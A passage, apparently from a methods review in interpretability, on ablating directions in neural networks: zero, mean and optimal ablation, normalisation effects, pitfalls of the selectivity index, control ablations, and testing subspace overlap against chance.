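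Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model, using sentences that it must complete with the correct one of two names. They ablated each attention head and each feed-forward layer in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation increased the loss by 11.1% as much as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so most of the increase measured by the standard methods came from spoofing. These figures are for whole components. A few directions within a larger vector may behave differently, but there is no obvious reason to expect that setting them to zero would be harmless.

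The constant in optimal ablation has no formula, so the experimenter has to find it by gradient descent, which Li and Janson start from the mean. In a test of several tasks, she must also decide which task's loss to minimise. A constant that minimises the loss on addition may be a bad one for multiplication, which would inflate the collateral damage. If she chooses a separate constant for each task, self-damage and collateral damage no longer come from the same intervention. Minimising the sum of all the tasks' losses avoids both problems, but it no longer gives each task its lowest possible damage.

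Mean ablation takes less computation, but the mean can also be a value that no input produces. According to earlier work that Xu cites, networks trained on modular addition represent numbers with sines and cosines, which places them around a circle. The mean of evenly spaced points on a circle is its centre, where none of them lies. If the circle is centred on zero, mean ablation is the same as zero ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that both methods can push activations outside their normal range, so it repeats its main comparison with three kinds of ablation. The results were consistent across all three.

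The choice between zero and mean ablation matters especially when gradients select the directions, because these can include directions along which the activations hardly vary. Mean ablation along such a direction does almost nothing, while zero ablation can severely damage performance. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient-based methods that selected components well when the replacement values came from other inputs did much worse when the replacement was zero. Running both ablations is also informative, because a task that fails only under zero ablation relied on the component's usual level and not on how the component varied between inputs.

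### The side effect of normalisation

Transformers rescale the activation vector before most layers. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, and a common alternative, RMSNorm, divides by their root mean square. A simpler version divides the vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). Zero ablation of the first coordinate gives (0, 4), which has length 4 and becomes (0, 1). The second coordinate rises from 0.8 to 1.0, although only the first was ablated. Mean ablation gives (2.9, 4), which has length 4.94, so the second coordinate becomes 0.81.

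*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives a formula for how a vector's length changes when something is added along a direction. For a removal, it reduces to ‖h′‖² = ‖h‖² − (u·h)². Zero ablation can only shorten the vector, and dividing by the shorter length amplifies everything left. Mean ablation puts a constant c in place of the removed component, which adds c² to the squared length, so it can lengthen or shorten the vector.

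Rushing and Nanda observed the effect when they ablated one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution to the correct answer was largest, the divisor shrank in all cases under zero ablation, in 98.75% under mean ablation, and in 90.66% when they substituted the head's output on unrelated text. For another head, in the last attention layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct answer's logit even though the head's own contribution to that logit was positive. The rescaling can thus hide damage, as can any compensation by later layers.

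The effect of the smaller normalisation divisor on a selectivity index depends on where the direction is removed. If only the final normalisation and a bias-free readout head come after that site, the smaller divisor scales all the logits by the same factor. This changes the loss but not the accuracy, because the highest logit stays the highest. At earlier sites, the amplified vector passes through more nonlinear layers and can change the model's answers on tasks that never used the removed direction.

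The usual control is to run the intact network first, record each divisor, and use the recorded values in the ablated run. In the example, the second coordinate then stays at 4/5 = 0.8. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) distinguishes a scale freeze, which fixes only the divisor, from a full freeze, which also fixes the average that LayerNorm subtracts. The frozen network is not quite the original network, so it makes sense to report results with and without freezing.

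Normalisation also affects the choice of directions. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that ordinary gradients include the rescaling and so underestimate the importance of ablated components. It treats the divisor as a constant when computing gradients. In the two-dimensional example, if the loss depends only on the first coordinate after normalisation, h₁/‖h‖, its gradient at (3, 4) points along (0.8, −0.6). This direction is orthogonal to (3, 4), because changing only the length of h does not change the normalised vector, so projecting it out of h removes nothing. With the divisor held constant, the gradient points along (1, 0), and the projection removes the whole first coordinate.

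The same holds at any site whose activations reach the output only through such a normalisation, for example the end of the residual stream. Each example's gradient there is orthogonal to that example's own activation. A subspace built from many examples can still contain part of each activation, because one input's gradient need not be orthogonal to another input's activation. However, the experimenter may prefer to work just after the normalisation, where the problem does not arise.

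### Which sites and which token positions

Removing a subspace at one site asks whether the rest of the network, from there on, needs what the subspace contained. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, show how local the answer can be. Their model, AION-1, estimates how far away galaxies are from images and brightness measurements. They erased one property, how widely a galaxy's light is spread, from the output of the first of twelve blocks. The tool was LEACE, which for a single numerical property is

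r(x) = x − σσᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

Here x is the activation, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations, and σ contains each coordinate's covariance with the property. Like mean ablation, LEACE leaves the average activation unchanged. It moves x only along σ, by a distance that depends on Σ, and it changes the activations less than any other affine map that leaves no linear trace of the property.

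Before the erasure, a linear predictor explained 90.3% of the variance in the property from the first block's output. Afterwards it explained none there, but 90.9% immediately after the second block's attention layer, compared with 91.2% in the intact model. The erasure still had an effect at the end of the encoder, where a linear predictor explained 86.5% of the variance in the galaxies' redshift, a proxy for distance, down from 91.8%. This loss was about five times the loss from LEACE fitted to shuffled labels. A single-site ablation can therefore do measurable damage even though the information is available again one layer later, and small damage is weak evidence that the network does not use the information.

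Removing the directions at every site blocks this route, but it tests something different. A direction that carries addition in one layer may carry something else in another, so projecting it out everywhere can harm multiplication for reasons unrelated to the original site. The experimenter could instead compute a new gradient subspace at each layer and remove it only there. This removes more directions in total, so she has to remove as many random directions when she compares the two.

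Token positions raise a similar problem, because attention moves information between them. If the experimenter removes a direction only at the last position, later layers can recover the missing information from earlier positions. Zhang and colleagues applied their eraser at all positions but fitted it to the average over positions. Its guarantee therefore covers only that average, not the individual tokens that the second block's attention reads. This may partly explain why the property came back so quickly, although their measurements do not establish how it did.

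*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) intervenes at every position except the first. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) describes a method for image generators that gives each token its own direction to remove. Xu's arithmetic networks have only two positions, and each readout head receives the average of their vectors. If both vectors have a component of 3 along u, removing it from only one leaves an average of 1.5, so half of the component still reaches the head.

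## Computing and controlling the selectivity index

Once the directions are gone, the experimenter measures how many percentage points of accuracy each task has lost. Xu combines self-damage, s, and mean collateral damage, c, in the selectivity index:

SI = (s − c) / (s + c)

Suppose removing addition's directions lowers addition accuracy from 99% to 69%, while multiplication loses 1 point and a third task, x² + y², loses 2. Then the loss on the target task is s = 30, the average loss on the other tasks is c = 1.5, and SI = 28.5/31.5 = 0.90. The index is 1 if only the target task loses accuracy, 0 if the others lose as much on average, and negative if they lose more.

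Dividing the top and bottom by s gives (1 − c/s)/(1 + c/s), so the index depends only on c/s, the ratio of collateral damage to self-damage. This ratio equals (1 − SI)/(1 + SI). An SI of 0.98 therefore means that collateral damage is about 1% of self-damage, while 0.88 means about 6% and 0.65 means about 21%. The scale is compressed at the top, so a fall from 0.98 to 0.88 means that collateral damage has grown about sixfold relative to self-damage.

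### How the score can mislead

The selectivity index (SI) is a ratio, so it does not measure how much damage the ablation did. If the target task loses 0.2 points (about nine pairs in a test set of 4,700) and the other tasks lose nothing, SI is a perfect 1, the same as if the target task had collapsed.

Ablation can also slightly improve performance on a task, which makes the damage negative. With s = 10 and c = −0.5, SI is 10.5/9.5 = 1.11, above the intended maximum of 1. With s = 0.5 and c = −0.4, it is 9. If removing addition's directions raises addition's accuracy by 2 points and changes nothing else, then s = −2, c = 0, and SI is again 1, the score for perfect selectivity. Setting negative damages to zero would keep the index in range, but random fluctuations would no longer cancel out, because the adjustment would keep chance losses and discard chance gains.

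The mean over the other tasks can hide a large loss on one of them. If the target task loses 30 points, one of twenty other tasks also loses 30, and the other nineteen lose none, then c = 1.5 and SI = 0.90. This is the same score as in the first example, although the ablation damaged a second task as much as the target. With only two other tasks, one of them unharmed, c would be 15 and SI would be 0.33. An experimenter can therefore raise the score just by adding unrelated tasks.

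Gains and losses can also cancel out in the mean. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes an earlier example from image classifiers. Ablating units that responded mainly to one class reduced accuracy on particular classes, but gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged.

Averaging the index over tasks, as Xu does, adds another distortion, because a task with negligible damage counts as much as one with heavy damage. If one task has s = 0.2 and c = 0, and another has s = 30 and c = 10, their indices are 1 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75. Averaging the damages first gives s = 15.1, c = 5 and an SI of 0.50. *Low and high frequency intracranial neural signals match*, a study of electrical recordings from the human brain, also averages before calculating its index of selectivity for faces, partly to stop small denominators from pushing the index out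 of range.

Calculating the selectivity index from accuracy can inflate it, because accuracy doesn't measure lost margin. Suppose a network performs two tasks, addition and multiplication, and removing addition's directions lowers the probability of multiplication's correct answer from 0.99 to 0.6 on every example. Multiplication's accuracy stays at 100%, so c = 0 and SI = 1, but its cross-entropy loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51. If addition's loss rises by 2, the index calculated from losses is (2 − 0.5)/(2 + 0.5) = 0.6.

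Accuracy also has a floor at chance, which is about 1% for a task with 97 equally common answers and 50% for a task with two. If accuracy on both tasks falls from 99% to 50%, the loss is 49 points in each case, but the network keeps half of its above-chance accuracy on the first task and none on the second. Dividing each loss by the difference between intact accuracy and chance gives 0.5 for the first task and 1 for the second.

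Loss has no upper limit, so a few confidently wrong answers can dominate the average. The margin between the correct answer and a competing one is less sensitive to such cases. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) score their interventions by the change in this margin, divided by the change that a much more thorough intervention produces. An experimenter could likewise divide each task's drop in margin by the drop from removing the whole activation vector, which would put tasks with wide and narrow margins on a similar scale. Each measure has drawbacks, so it makes sense to report accuracy, loss and margin together.

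### An index borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists use the same formula to describe single cells. Many cells in the visual cortex fire most for a bar at one orientation. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, give the usual index as (R_pref − R_orth)/(R_pref + R_orth), where R_pref is the response to the preferred orientation and R_orth is the response to a bar at right angles to it. *The Spatiotemporal Organization of Motor Cortex Activity Supporting Manual Dexterity* (2025) uses the same formula to compare a cell's firing rates in the reaching and manipulating phases of a movement. It uses the index only to express how strong a cell's preference is, and applies a statistical test to the firing rates themselves to decide whether the cell has a preference.

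The index has also caused problems in neuroscience. In *Organization of Neural Population Code in Mouse Visual System*, Esfahany, Siergiej and colleagues (2018) measured responses as changes in fluorescence, which can be negative. Of 26,186 cells, they excluded 663 with an orientation index below 0 and 1,871 with one above 2, nearly 10% in total.

Noise can produce a high score even when no response is negative. Mazurek and colleagues simulated a cell with no orientation preference and averaged ten noisy trials. The cell scored 0.58 on a related index, (R_pref − R_orth)/R_pref, which corresponds to 0.41 on the difference-over-sum form. The score was high because they took the orientation with the largest response as the preferred one. Directional ablation avoids this bias if the experimenter names the target task before she measures the damage. The bias returns if she tries several sites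 and reports the one with the highest SI.

Morcos and colleagues applied the index to the responses of artificial units, where it stays between 0 and 1 because those units pass through a function that turns negative values into zero. An index computed from damage can fall outside that range, because damage can be negative. They found that selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance. In their CIFAR-10 networks the two were negatively correlated, but this came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a smaller network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. Morcos and colleagues also point out that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low index. They repeated the analysis with mutual information, which does register such units, and got similar results.

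*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports a consistent result. In a fully trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, ablating the most selective units first did less damage than ablating units in random order.

These experiments removed units from networks that had already learned to rely on them. Leavitt and Morcos instead changed how selective the units became during training, by adding their average selectivity to the training loss with a positive or negative weight. In one image classifier, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked whether selectivity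 had moved from single units to combinations of units, and found that it had fallen there as well.

Damage is also an imperfect measure of importance. Leavitt and Morcos warn that a network may store the same information in several units, so removing one does little harm. A network may also store the same information in several directions.

### The damage matrix

Experimenters can avoid most of the failures described so far by publishing how much each ablation damages every task. In the invented example below, each row is an ablation of ten directions, and each column shows how many points of accuracy one task lost.

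| Directions removed | Addition | Multiplication | x² + y² | SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition's | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Multiplication's | 25 | 28 | 1 | 0.37 |
| x² + y²'s | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Random | 12 | 0.5 | 0 | – |

The mean SI of 0.78 misrepresents all three tasks by suggesting that they are fairly separable. The perfect score for x² + y² comes from a loss of only 0.2 points. The mean also hides an asymmetry between addition and multiplication. Removing multiplication's directions harms addition almost as much as it harms multiplication, but removing addition's directions hardly affects multiplication.

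Addition's own SI of 0.97 is barely above chance. Removing ten random directions lowered performance on addition by 12 points and hardly affected the other tasks. If we score that ablation as though its directions had been chosen for addition, the SI is (12 − 0.25)/(12 + 0.25) = 0.96. The score is this high because addition is the most fragile task, so an SI needs a chance value for comparison. The evidence that addition's directions are special is that removing them did two and a half times as much damage to addition as removing random ones.

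*Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports a full matrix of results for ten ablations of a robot's memory on sixteen tasks. For each ablation, it specifies which tasks should depend on the removed part and treats the rest as negative controls. Removing the record of the robot's route lowered the scores on two tasks by 90 and 46 points. The largest loss on any control task was 16 points, on a task in which the robot never records a route. Each cell contains 50 episodes, so this loss is a difference of only eight episodes. It gives some idea of how much a single cell can vary without a real effect.

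### Control ablations

Random directions are the simplest control, but ablating them may change the activations too little for a fair comparison. In a 128-dimensional space, ablating ten random directions removes on average 10/128, or about 8%, of an activation vector's squared length. Ablating a gradient subspace might remove 40%, and could do more damage for that reason alone.

A variance-matched control removes random directions along which the activations vary as much as along the task's directions. These are easy to construct from principal components. If the activations have variance 9 along one component p and variance 1 along another component q, then the direction cos φ·p + sin φ·q has variance 9cos²φ + sin²φ. Choosing φ so that cos²φ = 0.25 matches a task direction with variance 3. Zero ablation also removes the mean, so its control should match the mean squared activation along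 the direction instead of the variance. Morcos and colleagues used the same idea when they added noise to their networks, scaling it to each unit's variance.

Even a matched random direction can be too weak a control. Shih and colleagues added steering vectors to the activations of two language models and compared them with other vectors of the same length. They scored each effect relative to the effect of replacing the activations in all later layers with those from a correct run. In Llama, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.82, and the four comparison vectors ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In Qwen, the task's vector had an effect of 0.54, but three structured vectors, including one for a different task, had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. A random vector had an effect of only 0.18, so the task's vector would have looked specific to its task if the only control had been random. The same thing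 could happen with ablation, although this experiment added vectors instead of removing them. The damage matrix already contains a structured control of this kind, because each column shows what a task loses when the experimenter removes another task's directions.

An experimenter can also rely too much on the comparison with a control. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) removed components from a set it calls the bridge and, as a control, an equal number from outside it. It then measured the effect on a task that combines two simpler ones and on the simpler tasks. A positive relative score meant that removing bridge components was more selective for the combined task than removing control components. In some cases the score was positive even though removing bridge components had little effect, because removing the control components had damaged all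 the tasks. The experimenter should therefore report the control's damages in full, as in the last row of the table, and not only the difference in scores.

A single random draw can be unusually harmful or harmless, so a researcher needs many. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues compared a chosen set of four attention connections with 1,000 random sets of four. The chosen set removed 0.53 of the effect's score, which put it at the 99.6th percentile, while the median for the random sets was 0.06.

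### How many directions to remove

An SI at one value of k describes only the first stage of the damage. After Xu removed ten directions, addition accuracy had fallen by 10 to 35 points but was still far above chance. This does not show whether the network can lose addition completely and keep the other tasks.

Suppose two networks both have s = 20 and c = 0.2 at k = 10, so SI is 0.98 in each. At k = 40, addition is at chance in both, with s = 98. Only the first network can lose addition without losing much else, because its c is now 1 and its SI is still 0.98, while the second network's c is 49 and its SI has dropped to 0.33.

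The experimenter should therefore increase k until the target task reaches chance, and plot every task's accuracy at each value. Morcos and colleagues plotted such curves for units, using ten random removal orders to make sure that the shape did not depend on any one order. For directions, the experimenter can plot the same curve for random or variance-matched subspaces.

The end of the curve is uninformative because ablating all d dimensions reduces every task to chance. SI is then 0 if the tasks started at the same accuracy and have the same chance level. The curve is already less informative once k exceeds d/2, because two k-dimensional subspaces must then share at least 2k − d dimensions. For example, when d = 128 and k = 70, two tasks' subspaces share at least 12 dimensions, however separate the tasks are.

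### Intervals and cutoffs

A different sample of test examples would give slightly different damages, and a network trained from a different random seed might have learned the tasks differently. The robot study's intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling test examples, since all its episodes come from a single seed. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different seeds for each setting and calculated 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the results with replacement and recalculating the average.

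For directional ablation, the experimenter can resample whole networks, keeping each network's damage matrix together. She should test the intact and ablated versions of each network on the same examples so that differences in difficulty cancel out. She should also give separate intervals for s and c, because SI can become very large in any resample where s + c is close to zero.

No interval can correct for choices the experimenter made after seeing the results. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this double dipping and warn that selecting among noisy measurements can make an otherwise sound analysis circular. Suppose the true SI is 0.5 at each of six sites, and each measurement has independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the six measurements will be about 0.63 on average. The experimenter can avoid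 this bias by choosing the site and k on one set of examples and measuring the damage on another.

She should also decide in advance what would count as success. Shih and colleagues did this in an experiment on language models that they had trained to track a changing state. They altered one bit of the state inside the model and measured how much more often the model's next step followed the altered bit than the original. They then masked attention connections to find those that carried the bit forward. To count as the sole carrier, a connection had to meet four conditions:

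- Masking it removes at least 80% of the effect.
- Masking a matched control connection removes at most 20%.
- Restoring it brings back at least 70% of what was lost.
- The model's ordinary behaviour stays intact.

For a group of connections acting together, they classed a reduction of at least 70% as strong and one between 40% and 70% as partial. They fixed these thresholds before scoring and describe them as conventions, comparable to a significance level.

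In one version of the task, a single connection removed 94% of the effect and met every condition. In the other, the best single connection removed only 24%. A group of four removed 68.7% (95% interval 66.9% to 70.4%), and Shih and colleagues reported this as partial. Without a cutoff fixed in advance, they might have described a result so close to 70% as strong.

A similar rule for directional ablation might require the target task to lose at least 80% of its accuracy above chance, and every other task to lose at most 20%. Removing the same number of variance-matched directions would also have to lower the target's accuracy above chance by at most 20%. A result that only just met the first two conditions would have an SI of about 0.6, so the rule is lenient about the ratio but much stricter about the size of the damage. If addition in the table above started at 99%, it lost only 30 of its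 98 points above chance (31%), so it would fail the rule despite its SI of 0.97.

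## Comparing subspace overlap with chance

The selectivity index describes the effect of removing a subspace. An experimenter can also directly measure how much two tasks' gradient subspaces overlap. A low overlap suggests geometric separability, but unrelated subspaces in a large space also overlap little. The overlap expected by chance depends on the number of dimensions and the definition of overlap.

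### Principal angles and three measures

Two k-dimensional subspaces have k angles between them, called the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors orthogonal to those already chosen from the same subspace. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, UᵀV is the k × k matrix of dot products between the basis vectors. Its singular values σ₁, …, σ_k (the factors by which it stretches space along orthogonal directions) are the cosines of the principal angles.

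At least three measures of overlap are in use:

- The mean squared cosine is ‖UᵀV‖²/k. The squared Frobenius norm ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries, which equals σ₁² + … + σ_k².
- The mean cosine is (σ₁ + … + σ_k)/k.
- The mean absolute cosine between basis vectors is the average of |u_i·v_j| over all k² pairs of columns.

*Keep It CALM* (2026), a paper on unsafe content in image generators, uses the first measure. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) calls the second measure "subspace overlap", and *Arithmetic in the Wild* also uses it. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) reports the mean cosine and a variant of the third measure that compares only corresponding basis vectors (the first with the first, and so on).

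The three measures can give different values for the same pair of subspaces. Suppose that in four dimensions, one subspace has the basis (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the other has the basis (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). One of the four dot products between basis vectors is 0.6 and the rest are 0, so the principal angles are about 53° and 90°. The mean squared cosine of these angles is 0.36/2 = 0.18, their mean cosine is 0.6/2 = 0.30, and the mean absolute cosine between basis vectors is 0.6/4 = 0.15.

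The third measure also depends on the choice of basis. If we rotate the second subspace's basis vectors by 45° within that subspace, two of the dot products become 0.42 and the average rises to 0.21, although neither subspace has changed. *Fisher-IRG* reports both kinds of measure to distinguish a stable subspace from a stable basis. The third measure also cannot reach 1 when k > 1. Two identical ten-dimensional subspaces with the same basis vectors score only 0.1, because 10 of the 100 pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other 90 have a cosine of 0.

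### What random subspaces score

The squared dot products of a unit vector with the d axes of an orthonormal basis add up to 1. For a random unit vector, each has the same expected value, so the expected squared cosine with any fixed direction is 1/d. Two k-dimensional subspaces have k² pairs of basis vectors, one from each subspace, so the squared cosines of these pairs add up to k²/d on average, as *Grassmannian diffusion maps based dimension reduction and classification for high-dimensional data* (2020) also proves. Dividing by k gives the chance level of the mean squared cosine across the k principal angles, k/d.

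The chance level for the third measure is about 0.80/√d, regardless of k. The dot product of two random directions is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√d, and its average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times that standard deviation. The mean cosine has no equally simple formula, but it can't exceed the square root of the mean squared cosine, and for random subspaces it is usually about 15% lower.

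| Measure, for k = 10 | Identical subspaces | Chance, d = 128 | Chance, d = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared cosine | 1 | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Mean cosine | 1 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Mean absolute cosine between basis vectors | 0.1 to about 0.3 | 0.071 | 0.050 |

Suppose a paper reports an overlap of 0.1 between ten-dimensional subspaces in 128 dimensions. If this is a mean squared cosine, it is about two standard deviations above chance, since random pairs average 0.078 with a standard deviation of about 0.010. If it is a mean cosine, it is less than half the chance level, which would be strong evidence that the subspaces are closer to orthogonal than chance would explain. If it is a mean absolute cosine between basis vectors, the subspaces could be nearly unrelated or identical. The definition therefore matters for Xu's preprint, which reports overlaps of 0.06 to 0.12 without defining the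 measure.

The chance level depends on how overlap is defined. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) measures overlap between attention heads as a cosine between matrices, which gives more weight to directions that a head uses strongly. For heads of dimension 128 in a space of 768 dimensions, the paper derives a chance level of 128/897, or 0.143, and confirms it by simulation. The formula k/d would give 128/768, or 0.167.

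Small overlaps can also be well above chance. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) compared the weight changes in eight copies of an image model, each trained further on a different dataset. The mean squared cosine between two copies' subspaces averaged 0.179 across pairs, 9.9 times the chance level of 0.018, and even the least similar pair scored 0.130. The entry-by-entry cosine between the weight changes averaged only 0.083, with a chance level of 0.

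Random low-dimensional subspaces of a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal by chance. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) drew random low-rank subspaces in about 4,000 dimensions, roughly the size of a language model's residual stream, and found a mean principal angle of 88.7°. It therefore treats angles close to this value as near-orthogonal. Random subspaces that fill much of the space are not nearly orthogonal. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (2021) shows that if each subspace has half as many dimensions as the space, the angles spread evenly between 0° and 90° as the space grows. Random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space fall between these cases. The root mean square cosine of their principal angles is 0.28, equivalent to an angle of 74°, and the smallest of the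 ten angles is typically about 60°.

### From overlap to selectivity

A linear model shows how overlap relates to the selectivity index (SI). Suppose the activations are isotropic, meaning that they have the same variance in every direction, here 1, and a mean of zero. Task B reads the k components of h along the columns of V, so what it reads has a total variance of k. Removing task A's subspace leaves Vᵀ(I − UUᵀ)h, which has a total variance of k − ‖UᵀV‖². Task B has therefore lost a share O = ‖UᵀV‖²/k of its variance, which is the mean squared cosine. Task A has lost all of its variance. If damage means the share of variance lost, then s = 1 and c = O, so

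SI = (1 − O)/(1 + O)

If two tasks each read a single direction and those directions are 60° apart, the cosine is 0.5, so O is 0.25 and SI is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. For random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, O is about k/d, so SI is about (d − k)/(d + k). With ten directions per task, that is 118/138 = 0.86 in 128 dimensions, 246/266 = 0.92 in 256 and 0.995 in 4,000.

This baseline differs from the control in which the experimenter removes random directions. In the linear model, removing ten random directions takes an average share of k/d from every task, so s and c are about equal and SI is close to 0. A score of 0.86 is far above that control, but two tasks whose subspaces were independent random draws would get the same score. Such tasks would still be causally separable, since removing one task's directions would leave most of the other's variance, but the score would not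 be evidence that training had kept the tasks apart.

These figures do not carry over directly to accuracy. Suppose two tasks, with directions again 60° apart, each have two possible answers, and the sign of the activation's component along a task's direction decides between them. If the activations are isotropic and normally distributed, removing A's direction changes the sign for B on one input in six. Accuracy on A falls to 50%, because the removed component held the only information about its answer. The damage is 50 points for A and 16.7 for B, so SI is 0.5 instead of 0.6.

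Now suppose the network keeps B's component at exactly 3 or −3, and the activations have a standard deviation of 1 in all directions orthogonal to B's. After the removal, B's component averages 2.25 or −2.25, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Its sign would change only if it deviated from its average by more than five standard deviations, so B loses practically no accuracy and SI is 1. The same angle has produced scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 1, so an experimenter who measures accuracy should not treat 0.86 as the score to beat. Lost variance can be used to check the geometry, but the baseline for accuracy should come from the control ablations.

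### The dimensions that readout heads need

Two tasks can have a low overlap between their ten-dimensional subspaces and still share many of the other directions they use. With 97 answers, a full-rank readout head has 96 useful directions, which is the most that the gradients at the last site can span. In a 128-dimensional space, the 96-dimensional subspaces of two such heads must share at least 96 + 96 − 128 = 64 dimensions.

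*Probabilistic Schubert Calculus* (2016) notes that the number of principal angles equal to zero is the dimension of this intersection. At least 64 of the 96 angles are therefore zero, so the mean squared cosine is at least 64/96 = 0.67. By chance, it would average 96/128 = 0.75. Only the leading directions of the two tasks can be orthogonal.

Three such heads must all share at least 32 dimensions. In 256 dimensions, two heads could be orthogonal, but three could not, because they would need 288 dimensions.

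A head may not need all its directions. Xu reports accuracy above 99% from heads reconstructed at rank 64 with the trunk unchanged. If each task needed only 64 directions, two tasks could exactly fill 128 dimensions without sharing any, but a third would have to share. How much the sharing matters depends on the eigenvalues. If the top ten directions account for nearly all of the squared gradient length, the loss is not very sensitive to small changes along the others. The experimenter should therefore report the fraction that the top ten account for and plot the overlap for several values of k next to k/d.

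Cosines between the heads' weights do not measure how much the heads' subspaces overlap. Xu's companion paper gives one cosine for each pair of heads, presumably calculated by flattening each weight matrix into a vector. But the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0 when flattened, even though both read the whole plane. Random heads also have cosines close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.009 for heads with 97 × 128 = 12,416 weights. In the networks trained on three tasks, Xu found cosines between −0.01 and 0.008, which is about what unrelated heads would give.

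### Testing an overlap

The simplest test compares the observed overlap with overlaps between random subspaces. The experimenter fills two d × k matrices with independent draws from a standard normal distribution, orthonormalizes each matrix's columns and calculates the same measure of overlap. She repeats this, say, 9,999 times. If r of the random overlaps are no higher than the observed one, the p-value for an overlap below chance is (r + 1)/10,000. To test for sharing, she instead counts the random overlaps that are at least as high as the observed one. If the observed figure is an average over several layers and pairs of tasks, each repetition must average the same number of random overlaps, because averages vary less than single overlaps.

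This test assumes that the subspaces could point anywhere in the full space. Suppose instead that both tasks' gradients lie within the same 30 of the 128 dimensions. Random ten-dimensional subspaces of those 30 dimensions have an expected mean squared cosine of 10/30 = 0.33. An observed value of 0.1 is therefore far below chance in the space that the gradients occupy, although it is slightly above chance in the full space.

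In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) compared subspace overlap with chance in recordings from two monkeys that prepared and then made reaching movements. They calculated how much of the variance in preparatory activity was captured by the ten directions with the most variance during movement, then divided this by the amount captured by the best ten preparatory directions. For the null distribution, they drew random directions according to the covariance of the recorded activity, so that directions with more variance were more likely. The observed index was close to zero and lower than this null, so the two sets of directions were less aligned than expected by chance.

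For gradient subspaces, the experimenter could draw random subspaces using the covariance matrix of both tasks' pooled gradients. She should first scale the gradients so that neither task dominates the pool. She then multiplies random normal vectors by the square root of the covariance matrix and makes the resulting vectors orthonormal. The result still depends on the coordinates in which she measures angles.

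Two computations can be dependent even when their subspaces overlap less than chance, and one may feed the other. Elsayed and colleagues found that a linear map from preparatory activity accurately predicted activity during movement, even though the two occupied orthogonal subspaces. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, used the same index on recordings from people playing a chase game. The index was between 0.12 and 0.17 for neural maps of the player's own position compared with maps of the other characters' positions, a relationship they describe as semi-orthogonal. A linear transformation of the player's own map still explained 29% of the variance in the map of the pursued prey on held-out data.

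A permutation test instead checks whether the two subspaces differ at all. The experimenter pools the two tasks' gradients, shuffles the task labels and recalculates both subspaces and their overlap. If each input has a gradient for both tasks, she can randomly swap the two labels within each input. After shuffling, both groups are mixtures of the two tasks, so their subspaces should be similar and the overlap high. An observed overlap significantly lower than the shuffled overlaps shows that the tasks' subspaces differ, but they may still be far from orthogonal.

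*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows how much the two nulls can differ. It compared two eight-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space, one for the kind of person a language model is told is speaking and one for writing style. Their mean squared cosine was 0.182, which is over a hundred times the random level of 8/5,120 = 0.0016 but lower than nearly all the values obtained by relabelling (p = 0.0149). The paper concludes that the two subspaces are distinct but not independent. The p-value could hardly have been smaller, because relabelling used eight component subspaces, which can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways. The paper also used an effect-size cutoff, set in advance, that required an overlap below 0.30 and does not depend on the number of permutations.

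Estimation errors can make two tasks look separate even if they use the same directions. If each estimated subspace is mostly noise, the two will overlap about as little as random subspaces do. The experimenter can check for this by splitting one task's examples in half, calculating a subspace from each half and measuring the overlap between them. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) similarly resamples its data and compares the stability of its subspaces with a random baseline.

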